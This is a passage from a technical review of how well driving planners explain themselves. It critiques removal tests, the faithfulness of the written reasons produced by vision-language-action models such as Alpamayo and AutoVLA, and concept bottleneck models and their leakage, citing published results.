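| All with a low physics score | 1.00 | 0.99 | 67% | 0.31 |
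| Those the audit flags | 0.98 | 0.97 | 13% | 0.92 |

The insertion test removes the guaranteed 1.00, but the crude mask still scores highest, at 0.99, because it deletes the new object as well. A mask that deleted every object would score 1.00 on both tests. The stability scores therefore mean little without the last two columns. Of the objects the crude mask deleted, 72% were harmless and had never been relied on by the planner. The crude mask may make the planner steadier, but it doesn't show which faults the planner has.

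Guo and colleagues also audited SparseDrive, a published camera-based planner, on 81 frames of real driving. Removing an object that was relevant on physical grounds changed the plan by 4.6% on average, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%, a ratio of about 9.5. Removing the *most* influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average, and they conclude that the planner sometimes relies on an irrelevant object as heavily as on a real hazard. That comparison is biased because it sets the largest of dozens of irrelevant-object effects in each frame against the average effect of a relevant object. It would be fairer to compare the largest effect of each kind.

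The ratio also depends on how well the physics score identifies the objects that matter. In the artificial scenes, a stationary object more than 3.5 metres to the side has a ρ of zero. A child standing still at the roadside, four metres from the car's path, would therefore count as irrelevant, and a planner that slowed down for her would be marked down, even though a driver would have good reason to do the same.

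## Written reasons that name an object

Removal tests produce a list of distances. A vision-language-action model outputs a sentence that is easier for passengers to read, such as "slow down for the cyclist", along with the planned path. A tester can check the sentence by deleting the cyclist from the scene, but also has to find out whether the sentence helped produce the path.

### From camera images to a sentence and a path

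Language models predict each token, a word or part of a word, from all the earlier ones. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA turned such a model into a driving policy. The sequence starts with tokens for the camera images and the car's recent motion. The model then adds a sentence of about 40 tokens. A smaller network, the action expert, produces the path by refining random numbers over five or ten steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second. Equations of motion turn these into positions.

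*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert uses the images, the past motion and the sentence together at every layer. If *x* stands for the images and motion, *c* for the sentence and *a* for the path, the model samples *c* from p(*c* | *x*) and then *a* from p(*a* | *c*, *x*). The sentence comes first, so it can affect the path. But the path also depends directly on *x*, so the action expert can get information about the cyclist from the images without using the sentence.

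Suppose the car slows down and the text is "slow down for the cyclist". The text may have shaped the path, in which case replacing it with "keep speed" would make the car go faster. Or the text and the path may both follow from the model's internal features for the cyclist, so the text is true but the car would have slowed down without it. The car may also have slowed for a van, and the model added the kind of reason people usually give in such scenes.

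*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) puts the path into the same sequence as the text. The model has 2,048 extra tokens, each standing for a short movement of the car, and it outputs a string of them after the reasoning. It also has a fast mode that replaces the reasoning with a fixed phrase, so it can plan a path without giving a reason.

### Explanations written with hindsight

Free text can name anything in view, whereas a network trained on BDD-OIA can only choose from 21 reasons. Kim and colleagues began this line of work in 2018 with BDD-X, their dataset of human explanations for dashcam videos. But free text is harder to control. *Alpamayo-R1* criticizes later datasets for including vague advice ("be cautious"), irrelevant causes ("sunny weather") and events that happen only after the decision.

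NVIDIA's solution is to give annotators a fixed list of decisions but leave the causes open. Annotators choose at most one of seven speed decisions, such as yielding, and one of eight steering decisions, such as a lane change. They mark possible causes using only the two seconds before the decision, then watch the next six seconds to see what the car did. If the car is in a queue at a red light, under the guidelines they should prefer the stopped vehicle ahead over the light as the cause. This convention is sensible, but it means the training text gives one cause when a driver may have had two.

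Other AI models write most of the text. Zhou and colleagues had a larger model write AutoVLA's training explanations and gave it the driver's actual action as a hint. For *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked with the robotaxi company Motional to build a dataset of 20,000 difficult driving clips. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the explanations after seeing the path the car later took. Human experts agreed with 84.7% of these decision annotations and corrected or discarded the rest. Huang and colleagues call the results explanations of observed decisions and don't claim to have recovered the driver's intentions.

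A model trained on such text learns to explain why somebody else's known action made sense. The text can't describe how the new model decides, because it was written before the model existed.

### What the developers claim and measure

IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) describes the model's text as "showing the logic behind each decision". NVIDIA also writes that such text mirrors human thought processes. Part of the evidence is that models trained to write reasons plan better. On difficult scenes, the distance between the recorded path and the best of six planned paths fell from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road 11% of the time, down from 17%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were two to three points, so this difference is not evidence of improvement.

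These comparisons use separately trained models, so the benefit could come from learning to write reasons or from having the reason available while driving. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues trained a model called nuVLA with and without explanations, then switched off its text output in both cases. Training on all three kinds of explanation (spatial relations, decisions, and the risks of alternative actions) raised its planning score from 64.98 to 73.09 out of 100. As in Xu and colleagues' experiments, reasons helped as training material.

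They also trained a version whose planner receives the generated text. It scored 70.23, compared with 70.91 for the equivalent version without text, and took 1.7 seconds per plan instead of 0.2. So generating the reasons didn't improve the driving, at least in this open-loop test. The planner that received the text may still have followed it closely. In the standard version, the text can't affect the path because the planner never receives it. Motional (2026) announced the dataset in September as a way to help cars master human-like reasoning, which readers could easily mistake for a claim about explanations.

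NVIDIA's most direct measure of the link between the text and the planned path is a consistency score. A program converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The score is 1 if speed and steering both match and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA also used this score as a reward when training a small version of the model by trial and error.

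| Training | Quality of text (0–5) | Consistency of text and path | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Reward for text quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Reward for text quality and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| Reward for text quality, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

The rise to 0.85 shows that training can make the text describe the manoeuvre better, but the score doesn't measure whether the text names the right cause. If the text is "slow down for the cyclist" and the car slows down for a van, the score is still 1.

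Zhou and colleagues support their claims about AutoVLA's driving with benchmark scores and those about its reasoning with examples. NVIDIA reports separate results for the text and the driving of a much larger successor, Alpamayo 2 Super. It scored 0.433 on a reasoning benchmark and had an average path error of 0.911 metres for the best of six plans. Both figures could improve without the text having any more influence on the path. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of the field, lists interpretability as an advantage of these models but the alignment of reasoning with control as an unsolved problem.

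### Why comparing texts can't settle it

Researchers usually score a written reason by comparing it with a reference, and the simplest scores count shared words. If the reference is "slow down for the cyclist crossing ahead", the output "speed up for the cyclist crossing ahead" shares five of its seven words and gets an F1 of 0.71, although it gives the opposite action. "Brake because someone on a bike is in our lane" is similar in meaning to the reference but shares no words with it, so it scores zero. Huang and colleagues use word overlap only as a secondary measure, and NVIDIA has a language model judge whether the behaviour and causes match.

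A good judge would rank those two sentences correctly, but the score would still measure only agreement, because it doesn't take the path into account. In NVIDIA's experiment, rewarding only text quality raised the quality score while consistency with the path fell.

### Editing the sentence

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared driving models trained with and without various kinds of information. Manalu and colleagues report that planning stayed strong without generated reasoning, or even without images, but got worse without the background information supplied as text. The paper proposes that reasoning is a by-product of planning. But each comparison involves a different trained model, and testing a model that never learned to use reasons can't establish whether another model uses them.

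Manalu and colleagues' own study, from October 2026, tests finished models. They kept the images fixed, replaced the model's text with an edited version and let the model plan a new path. Any change in wording might disturb the path slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = (movement of the path after the edit) − (movement after a paraphrase)

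They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset, with three random seeds. The table gives the average effect in metres. For comparison, the last column shows how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Replaced by dots | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
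|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, another driving model, the presence of text matters more than its content. Manalu and colleagues take this as evidence that the content has little influence. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the changes of decision affected only part of the text. In ORION, they altered the justification that follows the recommended action, so if the recommendation stayed in place, the planner still had access to the original decision. ORION's planner also receives an internal summary instead of the written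 words. In AutoVLA, an empty space where reasoning or a fixed phrase normally appears is an unfamiliar input, which could by itself disturb the path.

Changing the decision stated in Alpamayo-1.5's sentence moved its path by 0.64 metres on average and the endpoint by 2.09 metres, so the text can affect the path. Yet deleting the sentence moved the path hardly any further than paraphrasing it. This is probably because the images already lead the model to the same path, so its own sentence usually adds nothing, while a contradictory one changes the path.

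The text's effect on the path is fairly weak. At 30 km/h, a car covers 53 metres in Alpamayo's 6.4-second plan, but perhaps 15 if it brakes to a stop. If the text fully controlled the path, changing "stop" to "keep speed" would move the endpoint by nearly 40 metres. Many of the edits involved smaller changes, so the text may still have influenced the path in some scenes, but the 2.09-metre figure suggests that the path seldom matched the text fully.

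Manalu and colleagues also examined the unedited outputs. Whenever the text gave a definite decision to go left or right, they checked whether the path ended on that side.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

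AutoVLA's text predicts the direction of its path well, even though changing the stated decision barely changes the path. A shared cause would produce this pattern. The navigation instructions AutoVLA receives, such as "turn left", are an obvious candidate, because both the text and the path can follow them.

The Alpamayo models do no better than chance, although the test may be unfair. Some of their sentences describe a small shift within the lane, such as "nudge right" around a stopped truck. If the road bends to the left, a car that nudges right will still end up to the left of where it was pointing. Measuring the shift from the centre of the lane would avoid this problem. Still, Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths ended only 0.01 metres apart at the median, so its text gave almost no information about where the car would end up.

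### Erasing the object that the sentence names

For the removal test, Manalu and colleagues chose the object to erase by extracting the phrase that named it in each model's own reasoning, such as "the stopped truck". They kept a scene only if the phrase referred to a single physical object that could be erased. An object detector found the object in the first frame where it was visible, and segmentation models traced its outline through the later frames of each camera. The researchers corrected the outlines by hand. The results don't cover reasons such as "the road curves", which have no object to erase.

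The researchers erased the objects with ObjectClear, the inpainting tool that their annotators had rated highest. The annotators rated 100 edited samples, balanced by camera view and object size, and judged the realism of each clip before seeing the original. After the researchers rejected images with visible traces, 157 objects remained for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

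Each model then wrote a new sentence and planned a new path from the edited images. The researchers read every new sentence to see whether it still stated or implied that the object was present, and compared each path with the manoeuvre in the text. For an original sentence such as "slow down for the cyclist", there are four possible outcomes.

| New sentence | New path | What this supports | What remains open |
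|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the cyclist | Faster | Both respond to the cyclist's removal | Whether the path followed the sentence, or both followed the images |
| Omits the cyclist | Unchanged | The sentence responds to the removal | Whether the cyclist never mattered, or something else also kept the car slow |
| Names the cyclist | Faster | The path responds, but the sentence doesn't | Whether the original sentence was right only by luck |
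| Names the cyclist | Unchanged | Neither shows any dependence on the cyclist | Whether the edit left a trace, or each had another cause |

All three models consistently stopped mentioning the erased object, which rules out the last two rows. Their paths changed less consistently. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text gave a stopped truck as the reason to "nudge right". With the truck erased, the text changed to "nudge left" because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. At least one of those explanations was wrong about what the car was going to do.

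Manalu and colleagues don't report how often such mismatches occurred in any of the three models, or how far removal moved the paths on average, so the test can't rank the models. It also lacks a control for changes in the text. Models sample their sentences, and a small change anywhere in the image might make them mention something else. A control could erase an object that the sentence *doesn't* name and count how often the named one disappears from the text anyway. This would show how much of the result comes from the editing itself.

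An unchanged path may also be copycat behaviour, because the input still includes the record of the car's own motion. It would help to combine the study's two methods by erasing the cyclist, then planning one path with the model's new sentence and another with the old one, "slow down for the cyclist". Both runs use the same images and motion record, so if the old sentence slows the car by more than a paraphrase would, the text itself is affecting the car's speed.

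## Driving policies built on concepts

In a vision-language-action model, the images affect the planned path directly, without passing through the written reason. A concept bottleneck prevents this by making the network first score each concept on a list, such as "pedestrian in the road", and then decide from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) set out the design and tested it on knee x-rays and bird photographs. Researchers have since adapted it to driving, although some of their versions again let information from the images reach the decision without passing through the concepts.

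### Two functions in a row

The model consists of two functions. Here *x* is the input, *c* is a list of *k* concept scores and *y* is the decision:

- *c* = *g*(*x*)
- *y* = *f*(*c*)

The input can affect the decision only through the *k* scores. Suppose a very simple policy has three concepts and combines them like this:

brake score = 1.0 × "pedestrian in the road" + 1.0 × "red light" + 0.6 × "car ahead braking"

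The car brakes if the total is at least 0.5. A bus goes past with a life-size picture of a person on its side, and *g* outputs 0.8 for the pedestrian, 0.1 for the red light and 0.2 for the braking car. The total is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the car brakes because of the picture. A developer who finds this in the recording can set the pedestrian score to 0 and run *f* again. The total drops to 0.22, so the car would have driven on without that mistake. Koh and colleagues call this kind of correction a test-time intervention.

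The same edit would change nothing in Xu and colleagues' network, because it produces its outputs in parallel. Other designs give the decision layers both the concepts and the image. Koh and colleagues point out that nobody can cleanly edit a single concept in such a model, because the decision layers may still get the same information from the image.

Editing a score tests only *f*. It can show that the pedestrian score controls the brake, but not that the score responds to pedestrians, since a score with that name might respond to zebra crossings instead. Erasing a pedestrian from the image tests *g* and *f* together, so a developer needs both tests.

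One correction may not be enough. If the bus's tail lights had also raised "red light" to 0.7, the total after correcting the pedestrian would still be 0.82. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that learn which concepts occur together and update the others when a person corrects one. This means fewer corrections, but it could be risky in a car. Pedestrians in the road and red lights often occur together, so correcting the model to "no pedestrian" might also lower its score for a real red light.

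### Training the two halves

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the model. The knee errors are root mean square errors on a grade from 0 to 3, and the bird errors are the share of photographs the model assigned to the wrong species.

| Training | What *g* learns from | What *f* learns from | Knee error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept labels | Labelled concepts and decisions | 0.435 | 24.0% |
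| Sequential | Concept labels | Scores from the finished *g*, and decisions | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Concept labels and decisions | Scores from *g* as it learns, and decisions | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | Decisions | Decisions | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Joint training minimises a single loss over all the examples *i* and concepts *j*:

L = Σᵢ [L_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(*g*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ), *c*ᵢⱼ)]

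L_Y is the error on the decision, L_C is the error on a concept, and λ sets how much the concept errors count. Xu and colleagues' loss for parallel outputs has the same form, so a reader can't identify a paper's design from the loss and has to check whether the model computes the decision from the concept scores. In a joint bottleneck it does, so training to reduce the decision error also changes the concept scores.

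This makes joint training more accurate on the birds, but the concept scores can stop matching their names well. This happened on the knee x-rays with λ = 0.01, where replacing the model's scores with the true values slightly increased the error. With better-trained models, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the knee error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the others without corrections but best after all ten concepts were corrected, because its *f* had been trained on true values. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes sequential training as a compromise, since *f* learns to compensate for the mistakes of *g* but can't change the concepts.

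A developer must also choose between graded scores and yes-or-no values for the concepts. Graded scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, which is called leakage. According to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), yes-or-no values prevent leakage but make the predictions less accurate.

A passenger has no time to correct concept scores in a moving car, so in driving, corrections mainly help developers trace faults. This is a reason to use independent or sequential training, but most driving systems that learn from concept labels use joint training.

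### Choosing the concepts

Concept labels are expensive, and leaving an important concept off the list limits what the policy can respond to. Researchers have handled these problems differently. Sawada and Nakamura added unnamed concepts to the 21 labelled reasons from BDD-OIA (*Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, 2022). Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues used no concept labels and had a language model write most of the concept list (*Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, 2023). Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues labelled a new set of videos (*Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, 2025). Motzkus and Bernhard looked for concepts inside planners that other researchers had already trained (*Driving the Wrong Way*, 2026).

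| System | Source of the names | Concept labels | Number of concepts | Scores cover | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawada and Nakamura | BDD-OIA | Yes | 21 named, 9 unnamed | One image | Available actions |
| Echterhoff and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and existing scene descriptions | No | 643 | Each video frame | Steering angle, distance to the car ahead |
| Karuppasamy and colleagues | A fixed list for the dataset | Yes | 17 | A whole clip | A human driver's next manoeuvre |
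| Motzkus and Bernhard | People who inspect examples afterwards | No | 256 | Each candidate path | Scores for candidate paths |

### Concepts without names

Sawada and Nakamura argue that people don't decide only from reasons they can put into words, so a model shouldn't be limited to such reasons. Their network learns nine extra concepts without labels. An added loss term trains these concepts to retain information about the image, and the network sets all but the seven largest to zero.

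They tested the network on BDD-OIA. The scores are F1, and Xu and colleagues' parallel network is included for comparison.

| Network | Actions overall | Actions, class average | Reasons overall | Reasons, class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with named concepts only | 0.661 | 0.610 | 0.412 | 0.292 |
| Bottleneck with nine unnamed concepts | 0.704 | 0.658 | 0.522 | 0.342 |
| Parallel outputs | 0.734 | 0.718 | 0.422 | 0.208 |

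The unnamed concepts raise both the action and the reason scores. The parallel network is still better at actions, but it also uses features of individual objects, which Sawada and Nakamura left out. Xu and colleagues' version without objects scored 0.704 on actions, the same as the bottleneck with unnamed concepts. So 21 named concepts seem to cost about four points, and nine unnamed ones seem to win them back. (Sawada and Nakamura list a score of only 0.601 for the whole-image network, which doesn't match Xu and colleagues' own table. If their figure were right, the bottleneck would have cost nothing.)

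The price is a less complete explanation. Heatmaps of one unnamed concept highlighted a traffic sign, traffic signals and the cars ahead all at once, so a display could hardly put it into words. A second weakness affects the named concepts as well. The network computes each action score as

action score = Σⱼ θⱼ(*x*) *c*ⱼ(*x*)

where the weights θⱼ also depend on the image. The image can therefore change the decision without changing any concept score, so this isn't a bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' strict sense. Suppose the network overlooks a pedestrian, and a developer corrects her score from 0.1 to 1. If the network has also given that concept a weight of 0.05 in this image, the correction adds only 0.045 to "stop". Training penalises weights that change sharply with the image features, which narrows this route but doesn't close it.

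Sawada and Nakamura tested agreement with the BDD-OIA annotators and the accuracy of the actions. Their heatmaps for "traffic light is red" and "obstacle: car" highlight sensible areas, but not when they used a different network to extract the image features. They didn't correct any concepts to see whether the actions changed, so faithfulness remains untested.

### Scoring video against sentences

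Echterhoff and colleagues avoided labels by using CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and sentences into vectors, with matching images and sentences close together. GPT-3.5 wrote descriptions of traffic scenes, and the researchers added others from nuScenes. Each description became a concept, such as "a photo of a car driving on a highway". Its score is the cosine similarity between its vector and that of the video frame:

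score = (image vector · sentence vector) / (length of image vector × length of sentence vector)

A transformer then uses the scores from a sequence of frames to predict the steering angle and the distance to the car ahead. Most of the tests used Comma2k19, a dataset of mainly motorway driving in California. The table gives average absolute errors on that dataset.

| Visual input | Steering error | Distance error |
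|---|---|---|
| 24 concepts | 0.38 | 3.48 m |
| 100 concepts | 0.27 | 0.22 m |
| 300 concepts | 0.43 | 0.60 m |
| All 643 concepts | 0.70 | 0.97 m |
| Ordinary image features (ResNet) | 0.03 | 3.79 m |
| ResNet with an earlier sequence model (GapFormer) | 0.08 | 0.28 m |

The full bottleneck predicts distance better than the same transformer with ordinary image features, but it predicts steering much worse, so whether it is competitive, as the researchers say, depends on the task. A hundred concepts work better than 643, perhaps because many of the descriptions are nearly identical ("a pedestrian crossing", "a pedestrian crossing crosswalk") and small images don't show fine differences between road signs. The difference may also be partly due to chance, because the researchers drew the smaller lists at random and report only one result for each size.

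GPT-3.5's concepts led to better predictions than human ones. With 270 concepts from each source, the distance error was 0.89 metres with GPT-3.5's concepts and 1.77 metres with those from human descriptions. This doesn't show that GPT-3.5's concepts make better explanations.

Besides the concepts, the transformer receives the car's past speed, steering angles and distance to the vehicle ahead. The video has four frames per second, so if the gap is closing at 1 metre per second, a model that repeats the last distance will be wrong by 0.25 metres, which is close to the best result in the table. The model with ordinary image features has the same history and does much worse, so the history doesn't explain everything. Still, as with copycat policies, a good prediction may come mostly from the recent past. A test with the history alone would show how much the concepts contribute, but the paper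 doesn't report one.

To test the explanations, Echterhoff and colleagues showed crowd workers short videos, along with the three concepts that most often had high scores. By majority vote, the workers judged at least one of the three correct in 94% of the nuScenes videos and 90% of the Comma2k19 ones. This is a lenient standard, and the individual ratings imply that only about 58% of the displayed concepts were correct for nuScenes and 52% for Comma2k19. The workers judged only whether a concept described the scene, and a correct description such as "clear skies" may have had no effect on the steering.

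One of the paper's peer reviewers asked the researchers to change concept scores and show that the predicted commands change too. The paper mentions such test-time interventions only as future work. The same reviewer asked for a quantitative evaluation of the explanations, and the paper does contain one, the crowd-worker study. After the researchers replied, the reviewer considered the concerns only partly resolved.

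The test would be harder here than in the braking example, because a tester who wants to remove "a pedestrian crossing" also has to lower the score of every near-duplicate concept, and a cosine similarity has no natural value for "false". For models without concept labels, testers commonly set the score to its 5th percentile in the training data for "absent" or its 95th for "present", according to *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which tests bottleneck models on synthetic data about robots. In that paper, correcting automatically generated concepts lowered accuracy. Overwriting the scores with the model's own yes-or-no answers lowered it by a similar amount, so the harm seems to come from how the tester overwrites the score rather than from a wrong answer. A tester should therefore also run this control with the model's own answers, and count only the change beyond what the control produces.

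### When the top concepts change

A display would show only the few highest-scoring concepts, so it matters whether those stay the same from one moment to the next. *DRIVE* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2024) retrained Echterhoff and colleagues' model and measured what share of its top concepts remained at the top after small disturbances. With moderate noise in the images, 34% remained. With slight changes to the network's parameters, 30% remained, and the share was about the same after replacing a tenth of the descriptions with synonyms and retraining.

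These figures probably exaggerate the problem. If "a pedestrian crossing crosswalk" replaces "a pedestrian crossing", the measure counts a lost concept, although a passenger would notice little difference. Grouping near-duplicates first would give a fairer result.

Lai and colleagues also added training that penalises changes in the top concepts, which raised the share that survived the image noise to 49%. Their retrained version of the original model had a distance error of 4.59 metres without disturbance, compared with the 0.97 metres first reported. They may have used a different part of the dataset, so this isn't an exact replication. The steering error fell from 2.34 on clean images to 1.75 with the heaviest noise. Noise shouldn't help, so there may be a good deal of chance in all these numbers.

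### Concepts for a whole clip

Some reasons for a driving decision, such as "vehicle ahead slows down", can't be identified from a single image. Echterhoff and colleagues score each frame separately and use the transformer to capture changes over time. Karuppasamy and colleagues instead give each concept one score for the whole clip. Their network merges parts of the video that are similar in appearance, position and time into a few groups, usually five. It then scores every concept on each group and averages each concept's scores across the groups. A final layer predicts the manoeuvre from the resulting 17 concept scores.

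The DAAD-X dataset has 1,568 clips of people driving. The network predicts which of seven manoeuvres the driver is about to make and doesn't control the car. One of its two input videos shows the driver's point of view, and cropping that video to where the driver was looking improved both the predictions and the explanations. A self-driving car has no driver's gaze to use, so these results don't carry over directly.

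The bottleneck lowered manoeuvre accuracy from 74.8% to 74.1% with one video network and from 72.5% to 67.0% with another. A more revealing experiment varied λ, the weight of the concept labels in the loss.

| λ | Manoeuvre accuracy | F1 of the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.1% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 74.3% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 70.4% | 0.40 |

With λ = 0, the network isn't trained to match its 17 bottleneck values to the named concepts, yet it predicts manoeuvres about as well as with λ = 0.5. Seventeen numbers are evidently enough to distinguish seven manoeuvres, even if they don't represent the intended concepts. A bottleneck model's accuracy in predicting manoeuvres is therefore not evidence that it uses the named concepts to make its decisions.

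Some of the concepts also nearly restate the prediction. The most common one is "left turn coming ahead", which explains little when a network uses it to predict a left turn. "Vehicle ahead slows down" is a better reason for braking because it refers to something outside the driver's own plan. Like Sawada and Nakamura, Karuppasamy and colleagues tested accuracy and agreement with annotators. Neither result shows that the concepts caused the predictions, let alone that they were the driver's own reasons.

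### Finding concepts in a finished planner

Motzkus and Bernhard started from planners that score many candidate paths and choose the best. They left the planner itself unchanged and inserted a sparse autoencoder just before the scoring step. This small network rewrites the planner's internal numbers as a combination of features, only some of which can be active at once, and then rebuilds the original numbers from those features. Their preferred version has 256 features, with up to 64 active at a time. A version with 1,024 features scored better on the driving benchmark, 0.552 against 0.497, but it spread information such as the car's speed over more features, which made them harder to interpret.

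The features have no names at first. For each one, the researchers look at the scenes that activate it most strongly and the parts of the image that influence it, then describe what these have in common. One feature responds to yellow road markings at left turns, and others respond to a car ahead. Some features have no clear meaning.

To test a feature's effect, the researchers replace its value with its average over the dataset and measure how the path scores change. Because this test intervenes on the planner's own computation, it provides evidence of faithfulness that the other three systems lack. It also distinguishes how active a feature is from how it affects the decision. In one scene, the left-turn feature was highly active but counted against the straight path the planner chose.

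The test can also reveal questionable reasons. Features for a car ahead strongly affected the planner's estimate of whether a path obeys traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest the planner had learned to associate stopping cars with red lights. If so, "car ahead" would be a faithful explanation of that estimate but a poor reason for it, since a car may stop at a green light or drive through a red one.

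They report that switching off features linked to errors, without retraining, made the policy better at avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. However, these are open-loop results, and switching off a feature affects every scene, including any where it was useful.

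## Whether the concepts carry the decision and mean what they say

Even when every decision passes through named concepts, the names can mislead in two ways. In leakage, a concept's score carries information beyond what the concept's name describes, and the decision depends on that information. In a reasoning shortcut, the concepts are wrong but still lead to the right action, as when a policy classifies every pedestrian as a red light and stops. Tests that expose leakage can miss a reasoning shortcut, so a developer has to check for both.

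### Information in the decimals

Suppose a policy has a single concept, "pedestrian nearby", and a display that reads "pedestrian" whenever the score is above 0.5. The training recordings often show pedestrians near the road, but the human driver brakes only when the car ahead is braking too, and the policy has no concept for that car. Training *g*, which scores the concept, jointly with *f*, which decides from the score, can reduce the decision error by encoding the car ahead's braking in the pedestrian score. For example, with a pedestrian in view, *g* outputs 0.71 if the car ahead is braking and 0.62 if it isn't, and *f* brakes above 0.66. The display correctly reads "pedestrian" in both cases, but it doesn't show that the decision depends on whether the car ahead is braking.

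The concept loss does little to stop this leakage. Scores of 0.96 and 0.99 would encode the extra information just as well, and the lower score would add only about 0.03 more to the loss on an image than the higher one, so even very accurate concepts can leak. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes the same point with a model that had to classify a person as male and whose score for "young" encoded the name of a basketball team.

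*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the decision *y* that the graded scores *ĉ* contain beyond the yes-or-no concepts *c*:

leakage = I(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = H(*y* | *c*) − H(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

H is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. Suppose the car ahead is braking in half of the scenes with a pedestrian. Someone who knows only that there is a pedestrian can predict the braking decision no better than a coin toss, so their uncertainty is one bit. Seeing the score lets them predict it perfectly, so the leakage in these scenes is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no decision.

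When the two halves are trained separately, nothing in *g*'s training favors such a code. But a score may still vary with things other than its concept, and in sequential training *f* can learn to use that variation. In independent training *f* learns from exact labels, so it can't learn to use the difference between scores such as 0.62 and 0.71.

Two works from 2021 drew attention to the problem. According to *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues described leakage as unintended information that the concept representations capture. Margeloiu and colleagues asked *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* and, according to Sawada and Nakamura, found that a bottleneck model doesn't use the part of the image its concept refers to. Sawada and Nakamura dispute this for driving, citing their own heatmaps. Heatmaps can't settle the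 matter, because in the example above a heatmap could centre on the pedestrian while the last two decimals depended on the car ahead.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage more clearly, using artificial data whose concepts were designed to carry no information about the answer. A bottleneck with graded scores still classified the data with high accuracy, which was possible only through leakage. With yes-or-no concepts, accuracy fell to about 0.5, as expected when the concepts are uninformative.

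### Putting a number on leakage

Leakage doesn't lower a model's accuracy, so ordinary evaluation doesn't detect it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* proposes training two simple classifiers to predict the decision, one from the true concept labels and one from the model's concept scores. If the first reaches an F1 of 0.70 and the second reaches 0.85, the scores must contain information about the decision that the labels don't. The paper's leakage measure repeats this comparison with the first concept, then the first two, and so on. It counts only the gaps where the scores do better, and scales their average so that 0 means no leakage and values near 1 mean a lot.

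Counting only positive gaps can miss leakage in driving policies, because poor concept scores also lose information about the scene, and that loss can offset what they leak. A policy that often misses pedestrians but leaks the state of the car ahead might show no gap.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses two scores instead. Concepts-task leakage is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the decision than its true value does. Interconcept leakage is how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do. The paper compares pairs of models with similar accuracy but different leakage, so a developer can't infer leakage from accuracy. *Measuring What Matters* applies both scores to four kinds of bottleneck model on its synthetic data.

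| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model has almost no leakage because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. It has nothing to gain by hiding information in scores that it doesn't need. A low leakage figure is therefore good news only if the decision really goes through the concepts. (The figures come from one training run per model, so the smaller differences may be chance.)

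Information is also hard to estimate reliably from data. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimated it with trained classifiers and found that the result depends on the choice of classifier and the number of features and concepts. They validated their measure mainly on synthetic data and left real datasets to later work.

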